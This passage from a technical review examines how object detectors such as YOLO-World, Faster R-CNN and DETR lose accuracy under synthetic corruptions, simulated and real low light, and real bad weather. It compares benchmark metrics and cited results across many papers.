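The 2019 paper plots its results for individual corruptions without giving the numbers. *VLOD-TTA* (2025), a paper on adapting detectors while they are in use, reports full numerical results for YOLO-World, a detector that accepts class names as text. Without further training, YOLO-World had an AP of 51.9 on clean COCO images at an overlap of 0.50. The table below shows its AP at the same overlap for each severity level.

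The pixel changes in the table come from *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), which measured how far each corruption moves COCO images from the originals. The paper reports peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, which converts to a root-mean-square change in pixel levels as 255 / 10^(PSNR/20). The conversion is approximate because the paper averages the decibel values over many images.

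| Corruption | Pixel change, severity 1 to 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 19 to 75 | 41.5 | 33.4 | 20.5 | 7.8 | 1.4 | 20.9 |
| Shot noise | 20 to 76 | 42.0 | 33.2 | 22.2 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 21.5 |
| Impulse noise | 26 to 77 | 36.1 | 27.6 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 0.2 | 18.1 |
| Defocus blur | 15 to 24 | 46.0 | 41.9 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 13.8 | 31.4 |
| Glass blur | 17 to 23 | 40.8 | 31.3 | 9.5 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
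| Motion blur | 17 to 30 | 44.0 | 35.1 | 23.1 | 13.4 | 9.1 | 24.9 |
| Zoom blur | 28 to 36 | 24.3 | 16.7 | 13.7 | 10.1 | 8.9 | 14.7 |
| Snow | 44 to 96 | 39.0 | 28.7 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 28.7 |
| Frost | 61 to 82 | 45.4 | 38.1 | 33.1 | 32.0 | 28.9 | 35.5 |
| Fog | 51 to 66 | 48.7 | 47.6 | 46.1 | 45.9 | 44.2 | 46.5 |
| Brightness | 21 to 86 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 49.0 | 47.3 | 45.0 | 48.6 |
| Contrast | 36 to 58 | 48.8 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 27.5 | 8.0 | 34.6 |
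| Elastic distortion | 49 to 32 | 46.6 | 42.2 | 35.2 | 30.2 | 23.6 | 35.6 |
| Pixelation | 11 to 17 | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.1 | 6.2 | 3.9 | 16.1 |
| JPEG compression | 10 to 15 | 38.7 | 30.3 | 25.1 | 14.0 | 6.5 | 22.9 |
| All fifteen | | 41.9 | 35.1 | 27.5 | 20.0 | 14.9 | 27.9 |

The last row gives both benchmark scores. The mPC, the mean over the five severity levels, is 27.9, and the rPC is 27.9 / 51.9, or about 54%.

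The 50% that Faster R-CNN kept in 2019 was measured with the stricter AP, so this result does not show progress over it. Measured with the same AP, YOLO-World's mPC is 19.1, between the 18.2 of the smallest Faster R-CNN model and the 23.4 of the largest. The comparison is somewhat unfair to YOLO-World, which is small and had no special training on COCO.

Other recent detectors decline in much the same way. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested three YOLO versions and RT-DETR, a fast relative of DETR, on corrupted COCO images. All four lost accuracy steadily as severity rose. The ranking of corruptions also seems fairly stable across detectors. In *VLOD-TTA*'s tests, Grounding DINO, another detector that takes text input, did worst on pixelation, zoom blur and glass blur, and best on fog and brightness.

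### What a single level hides

Some researchers use only some of the five severity levels. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a large comparison of detectors, reports results at severity 3. *WiSE-OD* (2025), which tests detectors for infrared cameras, takes its main scores from severity 5 on one dataset and severity 2 on another.

Testing YOLO-World only at severity 3 would have given almost the same average as testing at all five levels, 53% of the clean score compared with 54%. But it would have been misleading about individual corruptions. Under reduced contrast, for example, the detector keeps 81% of its clean AP at severity 3 but only 15% at severity 5.

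Becker and colleagues' measurements suggest why the contrast curve bends so late. Reducing contrast pulls every pixel toward the image's average value. If a fraction k of the original contrast remains, the root mean square change is (1 − k) times the spread of the original values. The five measured changes of 36.4, 42.4, 48.5, 54.5 and 57.6 levels fit remaining contrasts of 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5% almost exactly if the spread is 60.6 levels.

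The last step therefore adds only 3 levels of change but halves the remaining contrast. At 5% contrast, an image that used the full range from 0 to 255 has about 13 levels between its darkest and brightest points. Rounding to whole levels then erases much of the faint detail.

Glass blur causes a steep drop earlier, with AP falling from 31.3 at severity 2 to 9.5 at severity 3, leaving little room for further decline. Zoom blur does most of its damage at severity 1, where it cuts AP by more than half. It is the worst of the fifteen corruptions at that level, but seven others are worse at severity 5.

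The ranking of detectors can also change. Michaelis and colleagues tested their three Faster R-CNN models on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds realistic artificial fog to street scenes at three densities. In fog of density β, a fraction e^(−βd) of the light from an object reaches a camera at distance d. At 50 metres, that is 78% in the thinnest fog and 37% in the thickest.

| Training images | Clean | β = 0.005 per metre | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
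|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.4 | 30.2 | 25.1 | 18.7 |
| Stylised | 28.5 | 26.2 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| Both | 36.3 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 26.2 |

The standard model beat the stylised one by 4 points in thin fog and lost to it by almost 4 in thick fog, so the choice between these two depends on how thick the fog will be. The model trained on both sets did best at all three densities.

Gaps between models can also widen with severity in a related task, outlining camouflaged animals and other hidden objects. *COD10K-C* (2026) scored models on this task by the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0 to 1. Two models performed similarly under mild Gaussian noise and remained close at severity 5 (0.477 and 0.466), but under severe motion blur they scored 0.562 and 0.439. Two other models dropped sharply between severities 3 and 4 under blur, where the paper suggests texture stops being useful.

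Severity also affects how much a remedy appears to help. *VLOD-TTA*'s method, which adjusts a small set of the detector's parameters on each test image, raised YOLO-World's AP by 1.7 points at severity 1, 3.3 at severity 4 and 2.0 at severity 5. Mildly disturbed images leave fewer errors to correct, and at severity 5 most predictions are already unreliable.

### Small objects and badly placed boxes

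Blur and pixelation remove fine detail, so they probably make detectors miss small objects first, but the evidence is indirect. Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes, where Faster R-CNN did worst, contains many small objects. *VLOD-TTA* offers some support from undisturbed images. YOLO-World normally shrinks its input to 640 by 640 pixels, which causes it to miss distant cars and pedestrians. Raising the input to 1024 by 1024 increased AP on Cityscapes from 18.8 to 28.5. A direct test would score small, medium and large objects separately at each severity level.

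The evidence on how boxes fail is better. At severity 5 in fog, YOLO-World's AP is 44.2 at an overlap of 0.50 and 33.8 at 0.75, so it keeps about three-quarters of its score at the stricter threshold. Under zoom blur, AP falls from 8.9 to 2.6, so it keeps less than a third. Zoom blur smears objects outward from the centre of the image, and the detector seems to find some of them without locating their edges. Reporting only AP at 0.50 would miss part of this damage.

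Elastic distortion moves parts of the image, but the benchmark leaves the true boxes where they were. Becker and colleagues note that some of the measured drop in performance therefore comes from the misplaced boxes, not from the detector.

### What the average conceals

The detector's mean scores in the table are nearly the same under frost (35.5) and reduced contrast (34.6), but at severity 5 it scores 28.9 under frost and only 8.0 under reduced contrast. The means are therefore a poor guide for choosing a detector for severe conditions.

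rPC also depends on which severity levels are included. *SwordBench* (2026), a study of image classifiers, leaves out severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object. Doing the same for YOLO-World would raise its rPC from 54% to 60%. But including level 5 can make improvements harder to detect. Under Gaussian noise, for example, YOLO-World scores close to zero at that level, so a somewhat better detector might score only slightly higher.

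The benchmark weights all fifteen corruptions equally, though no camera is exposed to them equally often. YOLO-World kept 77% of its clean AP averaged over the weather group and 39% over the noise group. Two detectors with the same rPC of 54% could therefore perform very differently in use if one is on a foggy road and the other is behind a cheap sensor in poor light.

### Severity numbers are not measurements

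Severity levels are program settings, and the steps between them are uneven. Snow changes the image by about 70 intensity levels at both severity 2 and severity 3, and YOLO-World scored slightly higher at severity 3. Elastic distortion changes the image most at severity 2.

The same severity level can also differ in strength between benchmarks. Becker and colleagues compared the fifteen corruptions and four additional ones with 24 distortions from image-quality research and a newer set of 16 faults in cameras, image processing and data transfer. The image-quality set also includes a Gaussian blur, but at severity 1 it leaves the image unchanged. Detectors generally lost less accuracy on this set than on the original corruptions at the same severity level, probably because its designers wanted visible steps in quality rather than stress tests.

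For camera faults, a higher severity number doesn't always mean a larger change to the image. Faulty gamma correction, which distorts the relation between dark and light tones, changes the image by about 48 levels at severity 1, 8 at severity 2 and 38 at severity 3, possibly because the severity 2 setting is close to the normal correction. Becker and colleagues found that some camera faults make detectors fail abruptly, in ways that the older corruptions don't represent well.

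Pixel change is also a poor measure of a corruption's difficulty. At severity 5, the brightness corruption changes pixel values by about 86 levels and lowers YOLO-World's AP by 7 points, while JPEG compression changes them by 15 levels and lowers AP by 45 points. Michaelis and colleagues found the same tendency on Pascal VOC, where Faster R-CNN kept somewhat more of its accuracy under corruptions with larger pixel changes (a correlation of 0.45).

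One explanation is that fog and brightness alter the whole image but preserve local structure, while impulse noise changes only a few pixels but does great harm. Newer measurements fit the claim about fog and brightness well but the claim about impulse noise less well, since impulse noise on COCO changes the image about as much as Gaussian noise does. Blur, pixelation and JPEG compression are clearer examples of small changes that remove the detail a detector needs.

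### Comparing corruptions with attacks

*Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2023) describes adversarial attacks as the worst case for a neural network and common corruptions as closer to the average case. The distinction is useful, but the benchmark doesn't compare the two at equal size. Attacks usually change pixel values by at most 2 to 8 levels, while the smallest of the fifteen corruptions, JPEG compression at severity 1, produces a root mean square change of about 10.

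At the mildest severity, Gaussian noise is about 19 pixel levels on the 0 to 255 scale. This is consistent with a standard deviation of 0.08 on the 0 to 1 scale, or 20.4 levels, because clipping at black and white removes a little of the noise. YOLO-World kept 80% of its clean AP at this severity.

Chow and colleagues' untargeted attack left a Faster R-CNN with 4% of its clean AP on Pascal VOC, using changes of about 5 levels in root mean square. Gaussian noise must be nearly as strong as severity 5, or about 75 levels, to leave YOLO-World with a similar fraction of its clean AP. The detectors and datasets differ, so this ratio of about 15 is only a rough guide, but it agrees with the earlier finding that noise must be much larger than an attack to do the same damage.

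A detector's mPC is therefore little evidence of how it would respond to small changes, and even a high mPC doesn't show that it would withstand an attack. A fair comparison would require extending the noise scale downward and plotting both curves against measured change. The white noise in the quality set that Becker and colleagues measured comes closer, since it runs from about 8 to 24 levels and its mildest setting is about the size of a strong attack.

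For the other corruptions, matching by size would mean little, as the brightness results show. Judging by its name, the brightness corruption makes images brighter, and none of the other fourteen is designed to darken them. If so, neither mPC nor rPC measures how a detector copes with darkness, and the good scores for brightness aren't evidence about images taken at night.

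## Darkened images and photographs taken in the dark

The easiest way to test how a detector handles darkness is to multiply the pixel values of daytime photographs by a factor below 1. This lowers the brightness without adding the noise of a real night photograph. Detectors lose little accuracy in such tests on COCO. They usually lose much more in tests that add the noise or use photographs taken in the dark.

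### What multiplication does to an edge

Suppose a car with a pixel value of 100 stands in front of a wall with a value of 120. Multiplying every pixel by 0.1 darkens these values to 10 and 12. The difference between them falls from 20 to 2, but the wall is still 20% brighter than the car. The first layer of a detector computes weighted sums of pixel values, so its response to every edge shrinks by the same factor and the responses keep the same relative sizes. The network also adds constants that don't shrink with the image, which is one reason darkening affects accuracy at all.

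Darkening an image enough erases edges, because pixel values are rounded to whole numbers. If a car has a value of 100 and the wall a value of 120, multiplying both by 0.02 gives 2 and 2.4, which both round to 2. Fainter edges disappear with less darkening, so an edge between 100 and 104 is already gone at a factor of 0.1.

Darkening changes an image much more than a typical attack does, measured in pixel levels. Multiplying the pixel values by a factor k changes the image by (1 − k) times their root mean square, so halving an image with a root mean square of 130 changes it by 65 levels, and multiplying it by 0.2 changes it by 104. One of the image-quality distortions that Becker and colleagues measured is darkening at five settings, which change COCO images by about 4, 8, 16, 32 and 61 levels. The strongest setting is a slightly smaller change than halving the example image.

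The method of darkening matters too. In *Adaptive Low-Light Enhancement for Road Anomaly Detection*, Eje, Kolade and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to find potholes and speed bumps. They first simulated dusk with a brightness shift, which subtracts the same amount from every pixel value. Subtracting 110, for example, would turn the car black and leave the wall at 10. Under the shift, YOLOv8n's AP at an overlap of 0.50 fell from 88 to 5.6. The group rejected the shift as unrealistic and replaced it with a curve that darkens the mid-tones and leaves white unchanged.

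### Four detectors at altered brightness

In *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness*, Premakumara, Jalaian and colleagues (2023) tested two DETR models and two YOLOv4 models on COCO. They altered the images with AugLy, a software library that imitates the edits people make to photos on social media. The table shows AP for each change, but the paper doesn't state the overlap threshold.

| Detector | Original | Blur, radius 5 | Brightness × 3 | Brightness × 0.2 | Degraded pixels |
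|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 73.6 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 69.0 | 64.5 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 62.4 | 51.3 | 47.9 | 59.2 | 48.5 |
| YOLOv4 | 71.5 | 63.4 | 62.4 | 68.2 | 61.9 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.5 | 53.5 | 51.0 | 60.8 | 50.3 |

Detectors lost 3.2 to 4.5 points when images were darkened to a fifth of their original brightness, the smallest of the four losses for every detector. They lost 9 to 14.5 points when the brightness was tripled. Clipping probably explains the difference. A factor of 3 turns every value above 85 into 255, which removes all detail from the brighter parts of the image, while a factor of 0.2 still leaves 52 distinct levels. When Premakumara's group varied the strength of each change, accuracy fell at brightness factors below 0.2 or above 2, and at blur radii above 5.

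Newer detectors also tolerate darkening well on COCO. In *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics*, Niżeniec, Iwanowski and Gahbler (2026) tested five YOLO versions, from YOLOv5 to YOLO11, with brightness reduced to between 10% and 50%. Changes in brightness did less harm than noise or strong blur on COCO, but were among the most damaging disturbances on the group's own images of workshop tools. The training set for the tools began with only 439 photographs, all evenly lit, although the group added copies at 75% to 120% brightness. The group suggests that COCO's variety prepares detectors for changes in lighting. If so, a detector trained on photographs from a single workshop may lack that tolerance.

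### Fewer photons, more noise

Light reaches a camera as photons that arrive at random. If a pixel receives N photons on average, the count varies by about √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio is N/√N, or √N. Even a perfect sensor would have this noise, as *Photon Limited Object Detection Using Non Local Feature Matching and Knowledge Distillation* (2021) points out. Real sensors add read noise, a random error that arises when the electronics measure each pixel. If every photon releases one electron and the read noise is r electrons, the ratio becomes

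N / √(N + r²)

| Photons per pixel | Ratio, perfect sensor | Ratio, read noise of 5 electrons |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 99.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.7 |

Software that darkens a photograph scales the signal and the noise together, so a daytime pixel that recorded 10,000 photons keeps its signal-to-noise ratio of 100 until rounding errors become significant. In a photograph taken with a hundredth of the light, the same pixel would record about 100 photons and have a ratio of at most 10.

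An edge between a car and a wall is harder to distinguish from noise when the camera collects fewer photons. If a pixel on the car collects 10,000 photons and a pixel on the wall collects 12,000, the difference is 2,000 and the noise in that difference is about 148, so the edge is more than 13 times as strong as the noise. At 100 and 120 photons, the difference is 20 and the noise is about 15, so the edge is only about 1.3 times as strong. A detector can partly compensate by combining pixels along the edge, since 25 pairs of pixels improve the ratio fivefold. A nearby car has edges long enough for this, but a distant pedestrian may not.

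Cameras amplify a weak signal and its noise together. They also store brightness as roughly the amount of light raised to the power 1/2.2, which reduces the noise in mid-tones, relative to the signal, to a little less than half. With ten photons per pixel amplified to mid-grey, even a perfect sensor would produce noise of about 18 levels. The mildest Gaussian noise in the corruption benchmark is about as strong, and it lowered YOLO-World's AP by a fifth.

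A mixture of photon noise and Gaussian noise doesn't adequately model real sensor noise in extreme darkness, according to *Learning to See in the Extremely Dark* (2025). *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) fits its noise model to each camera at each sensitivity setting.

A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. A cyclist crossing the frame at 300 pixels per second blurs across 10 pixels at an exposure of 1/30 of a second, and across less than one pixel at 1/500. The camera's noise reduction and JPEG compression can then remove faint detail along with the noise. This loss of detail may explain why some studies, as *GenISP* (Morawski, Chen and colleagues, 2022) notes, found detectors more robust in low light when they used raw sensor data instead of conventionally processed images.

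The way the software shrinks an image to fit the detector can also greatly affect the detector's score. Niżeniec's group added strong salt-and-pepper noise to the full-size tool images. YOLOv8 scored 29.4 when the software shrank them by bilinear interpolation, the usual default, and 78.3 when it averaged all the pixels in each area. Photon noise is less extreme than salt-and-pepper noise, but averaging reduces it too.

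### Darkness simulated with noise

For their main tests, Eje and colleagues combined the darkening curve with noise that depends on each pixel's brightness. Their darkest setting also includes motion blur of 5 pixels. The images' average brightness is 46% of the maximum in daylight, 33% at simulated dusk, 21% at night and 14% in severe darkness. The table gives AP at an overlap of 0.50.

| Detector | Daylight | Dusk | Night | Severe darkness |
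|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | 88.3 | 86.1 | 61.2 | 32.4 |
| YOLOv12n | 89.4 | 86.7 | 57.0 | 30.5 |
| YOLOv8n | 88.1 | 85.5 | 59.0 | 26.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 77.9 | 75.5 | 54.8 | 21.5 |

The detectors lost less than 3 points at dusk but 23 to 32 at night. Brightness and noise change together in this test, so it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from each.

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested detectors that search for missing people in drone photographs. To darken each image, they converted its pixel values to light intensities, reduced the light, added photon noise, read noise and a blue tint, and converted the result back. On SARD, a dataset of staged rescue scenes, the mildest setting lowered AP at an overlap of 0.50 from 89.6 to 54.6 for Faster R-CNN, from 92.9 to 42.1 for RT-DETR and from 92.8 to 24.7 for YOLOv11. At the strongest setting, which left 4.5% of the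 light, none of the three detectors found anyone at its normal confidence threshold, and AP was 0.1 or lower.

On the camera's brightness curve, reducing the light to 4.5% multiplies the stored values by about 0.24. That is slightly less darkening than the factor of 0.2 that lowered the scores of Premakumara's detectors by under 5 points, so lost brightness alone is unlikely to explain the collapse. Noise is the most plausible cause, but the two tests differ in other ways. The drone detectors had trained on a few thousand well-lit images, and the results on workshop tools suggest that such detectors tolerate darkening less well. The blue tint may also contribute. Vinaykumar and Kamasani leave open how much each component matters and propose testing them separately at the same average brightness.

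The ranking of the detectors also differed between the two simulations. Faster R-CNN kept the smallest share of its accuracy in severe darkness on the road images but was the most robust of the three on the drone images.

### Tests on real dark photographs

*Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset* (Loh and Chan, 2018) introduced ExDark, which many researchers use for testing. Its 7,363 photographs cover 12 classes of object and range from scenes with hardly any visible detail to scenes at twilight. Loh and Chan estimated that low-light images make up 0.23% of COCO and 1.34% of Pascal VOC, so training on either dataset exposes a detector to few of them.

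Before any retraining, the detectors that Premakumara and colleagues tested scored 14 to 32 points lower on ExDark than on COCO. DETR with ResNet-101, for instance, fell from 73.6 to 51.9. These gaps are several times larger than the losses from darkening COCO images, but they don't measure the effect of darkness alone, because ExDark contains different scenes and fewer classes. Loh and Chan also drew some of ExDark's photographs from COCO and Pascal VOC, so a detector may be tested on images it was trained on, which would raise its score.

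Detection was worse on real night images from drones. Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran their YOLOv11 on 300 dusk and night images from another drone dataset, VisDrone, and it found 2 of 759 people. But these images show city scenes with artificial light, and the detector had been trained on rescue scenes. Without a test on daytime VisDrone images, it is unclear how much of the failure is due to the dark.

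Photographs of the same scene at two exposures avoid this problem. *Crafting Object Detection in Very Low Light* (Hong, Wei and colleagues, 2021) provides them in LOD, a dataset of 2,230 low-light raw images with eight object classes. *FreqAdapt* (2026) describes LOD as including long and short exposures of each scene. Comparing a detector's scores on the two versions would show how much low light lowers them, because the objects are the same in both.

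Mahin and Das (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained detectors only on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them at night and in bad weather. DETR had the lowest score on their robustness index, 0.69, but the index covers changed conditions in general, so it doesn't isolate the drop in performance at night.

The degree of darkness also affects detection in real night images. In *NOD (Night Object Detection) Dataset*, Morawski, Chen and colleagues (2021) call low light extreme when it hides most of an object's edges. They found that detectors had moderate difficulty in non-extreme conditions and great difficulty in extreme ones, and that training on low-light images did not close the gap.

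Scaling down pixel values is a reasonable test for images that are dark but contain little noise, such as a sunlit scene photographed with too short an exposure or a video dimmed by software. It underestimates how much accuracy a detector loses when the camera has to amplify a weak signal, especially if the objects are small or moving. An engineer can check for this by measuring how much brightness varies within a plain surface, such as a wall, in real night images. If that variation is comparable to the change in brightness at the objects' edges, a test without noise is a poor guide to performance at night.

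### Training on synthetic darkness

Premakumara's group retrained the detectors with darkened images making up 20%, 50% or 70% of the training set, then tested them on ExDark.

| Detector | No darkened images | 20% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 51.9 | 61.4 | 70.6 | 76.5 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 48.3 | 58.6 | 62.6 | 66.9 |
| YOLOv4 | 49.5 | 60.5 | 61.6 | 62.5 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 32.5 | 38.6 | 42.6 | 56.7 |

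The gains of 13 to 25 points are large, but the darkened images may not account for all of them. The detectors in the first column have exactly the same COCO scores as the original detectors, so they may have had no additional training. With 70% darkened images, scores on ordinary COCO images also rose by 1 to 5 points, which suggests that further training itself helped. A fair control would train each detector for just as long on undarkened images.

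The drone tests are less encouraging. Vinaykumar and Kamasani added images darkened at their two milder settings to the training data. At the strongest setting, which the detectors had not trained on, the share of people found rose from zero to 12% for Faster R-CNN, 6% for RT-DETR and 19% for YOLOv11. On the real night images, YOLOv11 found 4 of the 759 people, up from 2. Averaged over other disturbances, such as smoke and glare, the share of people found after this training rose by 3.7 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and fell by 4.3 for RT-DETR.

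More realistic simulation may help. Hong's group published software that converts an ordinary image back to approximate raw sensor data before adding noise, so the noise enters where it would in a camera. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) offers some support from a related task, training networks to brighten images. YOLOv5 scored higher on ExDark when the images were brightened by a network trained on darkness simulated in raw data than by one trained on darkness simulated in finished images. But the two networks had different designs, so the simulation may not account for the whole gain.

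*Multitask AET with Orthogonal Tangent Regularity for Dark Object Detection* (2022) cites its good results on ExDark as evidence that its simulated darkness is realistic. But its detectors were also trained on 80% of the ExDark images, so their scores don't show how well training on synthetic darkness works without real night photographs.

### Brightening the image first

An engineer can brighten dark images before passing them to the detector instead of retraining it. Plain brightening multiplies noise as well as signal, so it doesn't improve the signal-to-noise ratio, but it can still help by bringing pixel values closer to those in the detector's training images. *SID-NISM* (2020) reports a small benefit for a YOLOv2 detector trained on ordinary images. The detector's AP on ExDark rose from 31.5 to 33.4 with the paper's own method and to 34.0 with an older method, LIME.

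Whether brightening helps depends on how dark the scene is and on the detector. Eje's group brightened the simulated dark images with SCI, a small network that estimates how strongly each part of an image is lit and divides the pixel values by that estimate. The table shows how much this changed AP.

| Detector | Dusk | Night | Severe darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | −13.9 | +6.7 | +6.3 |
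| YOLOv12n | −16.1 | +3.1 | +6.3 |
| YOLOv8n | −14.2 | −0.8 | +1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | −23.2 | −10.6 | −0.7 |

At dusk the detectors had lost almost nothing, so brightening could restore little but could introduce errors. Eje and colleagues therefore chose how to treat each image by its average brightness. They left the brightest images unchanged, brightened darker ones moderately, and removed noise from the darkest before brightening them strongly. At dusk, every detector still scored 1.4 to 6.8 points lower than without brightening, although on a separate set of test images three of the four came within 0.7 points of their scores without brightening. At night, the method raised RT-DETR's score by 4.5 points and lowered Faster R-CNN's by 14.1.

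Brightening can also create false detections. In an ExDark example from *Towards Perfection* (2025), a detector misidentified a crumpled piece of paper as a cat after three methods brightened the image.

A detector can adapt to such errors if it trains on brightened images. *Retinexformer* (2023) trained a YOLOv3 detector from scratch on brightened ExDark images. The detector reached an AP of 66.1 with the paper's own brightening method, and 65.6 and 65.3 with two leading alternatives, so the choice among the three made less than a point of difference.

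## Synthetic corruptions and real weather

Tests with artificial fog are useful to an engineer only if the results carry over to real fog. A synthetic test might correctly rank two detectors but give a poor estimate of how many cars either will miss in real fog. Researchers first debated whether synthetic results carry over in studies of image classifiers, for which they had many more models and test sets.

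### The dispute over image classifiers

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, including corruptions and PGD attacks. Others used unmodified photographs from new sources, such as ImageNetV2, a second test set that some of the same researchers had collected earlier by following the original ImageNet procedure.

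A classifier that is more accurate on the standard test is usually more accurate on new photographs too, so a high score on the new ones doesn't prove robustness. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still ahead, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. Taori's group therefore measured effective robustness:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed test, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy that ordinary models with the same acc₁ reach on the changed test. If ordinary models with 80% accuracy on the standard test fall to 70% on the changed test, a model that falls from 80% to 73% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

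Effective robustness to corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other. For effective robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Training on far more data helped most consistently, but the best model trained this way only reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

ImageNetV2 is a poor test of robustness to weather, however, because its collectors tried to reproduce ordinary ImageNet photographs. We have little reason to expect a classifier that copes well with fog to do better on them. The low correlation is good evidence against using an average corruption score as a general measure of robustness, but it does not show whether performance in artificial fog predicts performance in real fog. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that robustness to particular corruptions may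 predict robustness to particular natural changes.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested a closer match between real and artificial corruptions. They collected 1,000 photographs from Flickr by searching for object names with the word "blurry", and compared errors on these photographs with errors under four artificial blurs. The table shows the error rates of a ResNet-50 classifier trained in nine ways. AugMix combines simple random edits of the training images, and DeepAugment passes the images through an image-processing network whose internal values have been scrambled.

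| Training | Clean error | Artificial blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| Ten times more labelled data | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 |
| Added attention modules | 22.4 | 62 | 56.5 |
| Speckle noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 |
| Stylised images | 25.4 | 61 | 56.7 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| Adversarial attacks | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |

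The two blur columns have a correlation of 0.88, or 0.96 without the classifier trained on attacks. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix gave the lowest error on real blur. Its clean error was slightly higher than that of standard training, so better clean accuracy can't explain the gain. The combination lowered error by 20 points under artificial blur but by only 7 on real blurry photographs, so the synthetic test overstated the improvement nearly threefold, although it ranked the classifiers well.

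The same combination also lowered the error from 63.9% to 53.2% on cartoons, embroidery, sculptures and other renditions of objects. Taori's group confirmed this result and calculated an effective robustness of 11.2 points for it.

Training on altered images did not help with every natural change. A shopfront classifier trained on street images from North America had an error rate of 27.2% there, 28.6% on images from an older camera and 56.7% in France. The methods that train on altered images add no pictures of French shopfronts, and they left the error in France between 55.4% and 59.3%.

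The two sets of results are compatible. Performance on artificial blur predicted performance on real blur, while average performance across many corruptions predicted little about performance on photographs that differ in other ways.

### Six natural changes for detectors

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*, applied effective robustness to detectors. They searched the internet for COCO's 80 classes of object in bad weather and in paintings, handicrafts, cartoons, tattoos and sketches, and labelled 26,624 objects in 6,782 images. They then fitted a line to the scores of 11 classic detectors and defined

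effective robustness = AP on COCO-O − 0.45 × AP on COCO

A detector that scores 40 on COCO should therefore score about 18 on COCO-O. Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone scored 37.4 on COCO and 16.4 on COCO-O, slightly below the line. Its AP was 25.1 in bad weather and 9.8 on sketches.

Five of the six groups are unrelated to weather, so the average can mislead anyone choosing a detector for outdoor use. DETR had an effective robustness of −1.8, and Mao and colleagues conclude that detection transformers are more vulnerable to natural changes. In bad weather, though, DETR scored 30.0, while Cascade R-CNN, which had a similar clean score, scored 27.8. DETR fell behind on sketches, cartoons, paintings and other artwork.

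Four of the detectors also appear in Michaelis and colleagues' corruption benchmark, which allows a small comparison of their synthetic scores (mPC, the average over all fifteen corruptions) with their results in real weather.

| Detector | Clean AP | mPC | AP in real weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 18.2 | 25.1 |
| Cascade R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 40.3 | 20.1 | 27.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 39.4 | 20.9 | 30.3 |
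| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 41.2 | 22.3 | 31.6 |

Both tests rank the four detectors in the same order. Clean AP ranks Cascade R-CNN above the ResNet-101 model, but the ResNet-101 model did better in real weather. Four detectors are too few to prove much, and the two research groups tested separately trained copies, whose clean scores differ by up to about a point.

Training on stylised images, which had improved Faster R-CNN's mPC, also raised its score on COCO-O from 16.4 to 20.4. COCO-O's paintings and cartoons resemble the stylised training images, so they may account for more of this gain than its weather images do. A version of SSD trained to resist attacks scored lower than the ordinary one, with 31.0 compared to 42.0 on COCO and 13.7 compared to 18.7 on COCO-O.

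The best detector, EVA, scored 64.2 on COCO and 57.8 on COCO-O, for an effective robustness of about 29 points. Its backbone has roughly a billion parameters, and it was trained on extra data. Mao's group cautions that such detectors may already have seen similar sketches and cartoons in training. The best detector trained without extra data had an effective robustness of about 8 points.

### Real streets in bad weather

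*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares synthetic corruptions with real conditions using ACDC, a dataset of real driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The study tests segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, not object detectors. The networks' average score under synthetic corruptions at severity 3 had a very strong positive correlation with their score on ACDC. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* also reports positive correlations between individual corruptions, such as snow and fog, and the matching real conditions.

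The first of these papers goes too far in concluding that researchers don't need to collect images in the wild. Better networks tend to score higher on every test, so some of the correlation would probably appear even if corruptions had nothing to do with weather. Taori's correction for clean accuracy would show how much of it remains. Even if the correlation were perfect, researchers could only use the synthetic scores to rank the networks, not to tell how many errors each makes in real snow.

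### Open-vocabulary detectors under graded disturbances

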